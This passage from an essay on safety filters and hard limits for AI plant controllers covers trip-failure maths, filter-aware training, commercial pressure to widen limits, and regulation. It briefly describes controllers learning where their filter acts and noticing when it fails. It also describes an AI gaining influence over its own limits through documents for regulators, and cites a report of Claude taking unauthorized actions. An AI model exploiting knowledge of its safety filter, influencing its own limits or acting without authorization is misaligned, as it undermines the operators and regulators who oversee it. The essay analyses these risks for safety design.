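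Ignorance also has a cost. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), earlier studies found that a controller unaware of its safety filter may attempt unsafe actions again and again. For the pressure trip, this could be almost as bad as a controller that picks its moment. If the controller drives the plant to the trip point at random, D times a year, and λ is the trip's failure rate, the expected number of accidents a year is

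λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)].

With λ = 0.01 and a test every year, so that T = 1, this gives:

| When the plant needs the trip | Accidents a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, once in ten years | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| By chance, once a year | 0.0037 | 270 years |
| By chance, ten times a year | 0.009 | 110 years |
| Only when the trip has failed | 0.01 | 100 years |

A controller that blunders into the limit ten times a year will usually do so before the next test has found a hidden failure.

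Developers can reduce the number of blunders by training the controller with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a controller trained and used with a perfect filter need not perform worse than the best controller that respects the limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the approach to robots in a touchdown game. The filter corrects the robots during training, and they learn strategies that avoid its corrections.

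This makes the robots rely on the filter less, but they also learn where the filter acts, even if nobody tells them. A controller could use that knowledge to notice that the filter had stopped working. Engineers could test for this in simulation by switching the filter off without warning and checking whether the controller's behaviour changes. In that game the filter is a learned system, so it may make errors that a simple pressure switch would not.

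The larger drawback of a narrow controller is that it can do only narrow work. A company can recover some of the lost ability by letting a general AI suggest targets while a narrow controller runs the plant within its limits. This is compatible with guidance from CISA, which advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved and concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants.

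### Commercial pressure and the law

These measures all depend on the limit staying where the engineers put it. Critics of relying on hard limits argue that companies will widen them, because needless stops cost money today, while the accident the limit guards against may never happen.

Suppose that loosening a trip setting saves a plant one false shutdown a year, worth $200,000, but doubles the accident rate from once in 2,000 years to once in 1,000. If an accident costs $500 million, the extra risk costs an average of $250,000 a year, which is more than the change saves. But the manager who makes the change will see the saving every year and almost certainly never see the accident. And if the neighbours would bear half the damage, the company's share of the extra risk is only $125,000 a year, so the change is profitable for the company.

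The more a capable AI could achieve without a limit, the more tempting it is to raise it. Small increases also add up. A company that raises a cap by 5 per cent every quarter will have a cap about 2.7 times as high after five years, and each year without an accident will seem to justify the next increase.

Financial firms have let limits drift, as Citigroup did with its pandemic price control, although carelessness could explain that as easily as commercial pressure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused or slowed some training and releases, but that neither was stopping. Both companies accepted some delay for safety, which is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always override safety, though it doesn't show how much delay they would tolerate.

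The law can decide who sets a limit, as the Market Access Rule and the EU's Machinery Regulation do. Such rules work well against influence by the controller, but less well against a company that profits from a wider limit and has the legal right to set it, such as a broker trading with its own money. A stronger law would require approval from someone who gains nothing from changing the limit, and would make temporary increases expire automatically.

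The rules for AI in industrial plants are less developed. CISA's principles are guidance, and they note that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office and business computing, not plant controls.

Whoever approves a limit has to know when it changes, but the FAA's specialists may not have known when Boeing raised the limit on MCAS. If a company lets an AI prepare the documents that its regulator reads, the AI gains some influence over its own limits, even if it cannot change them directly.
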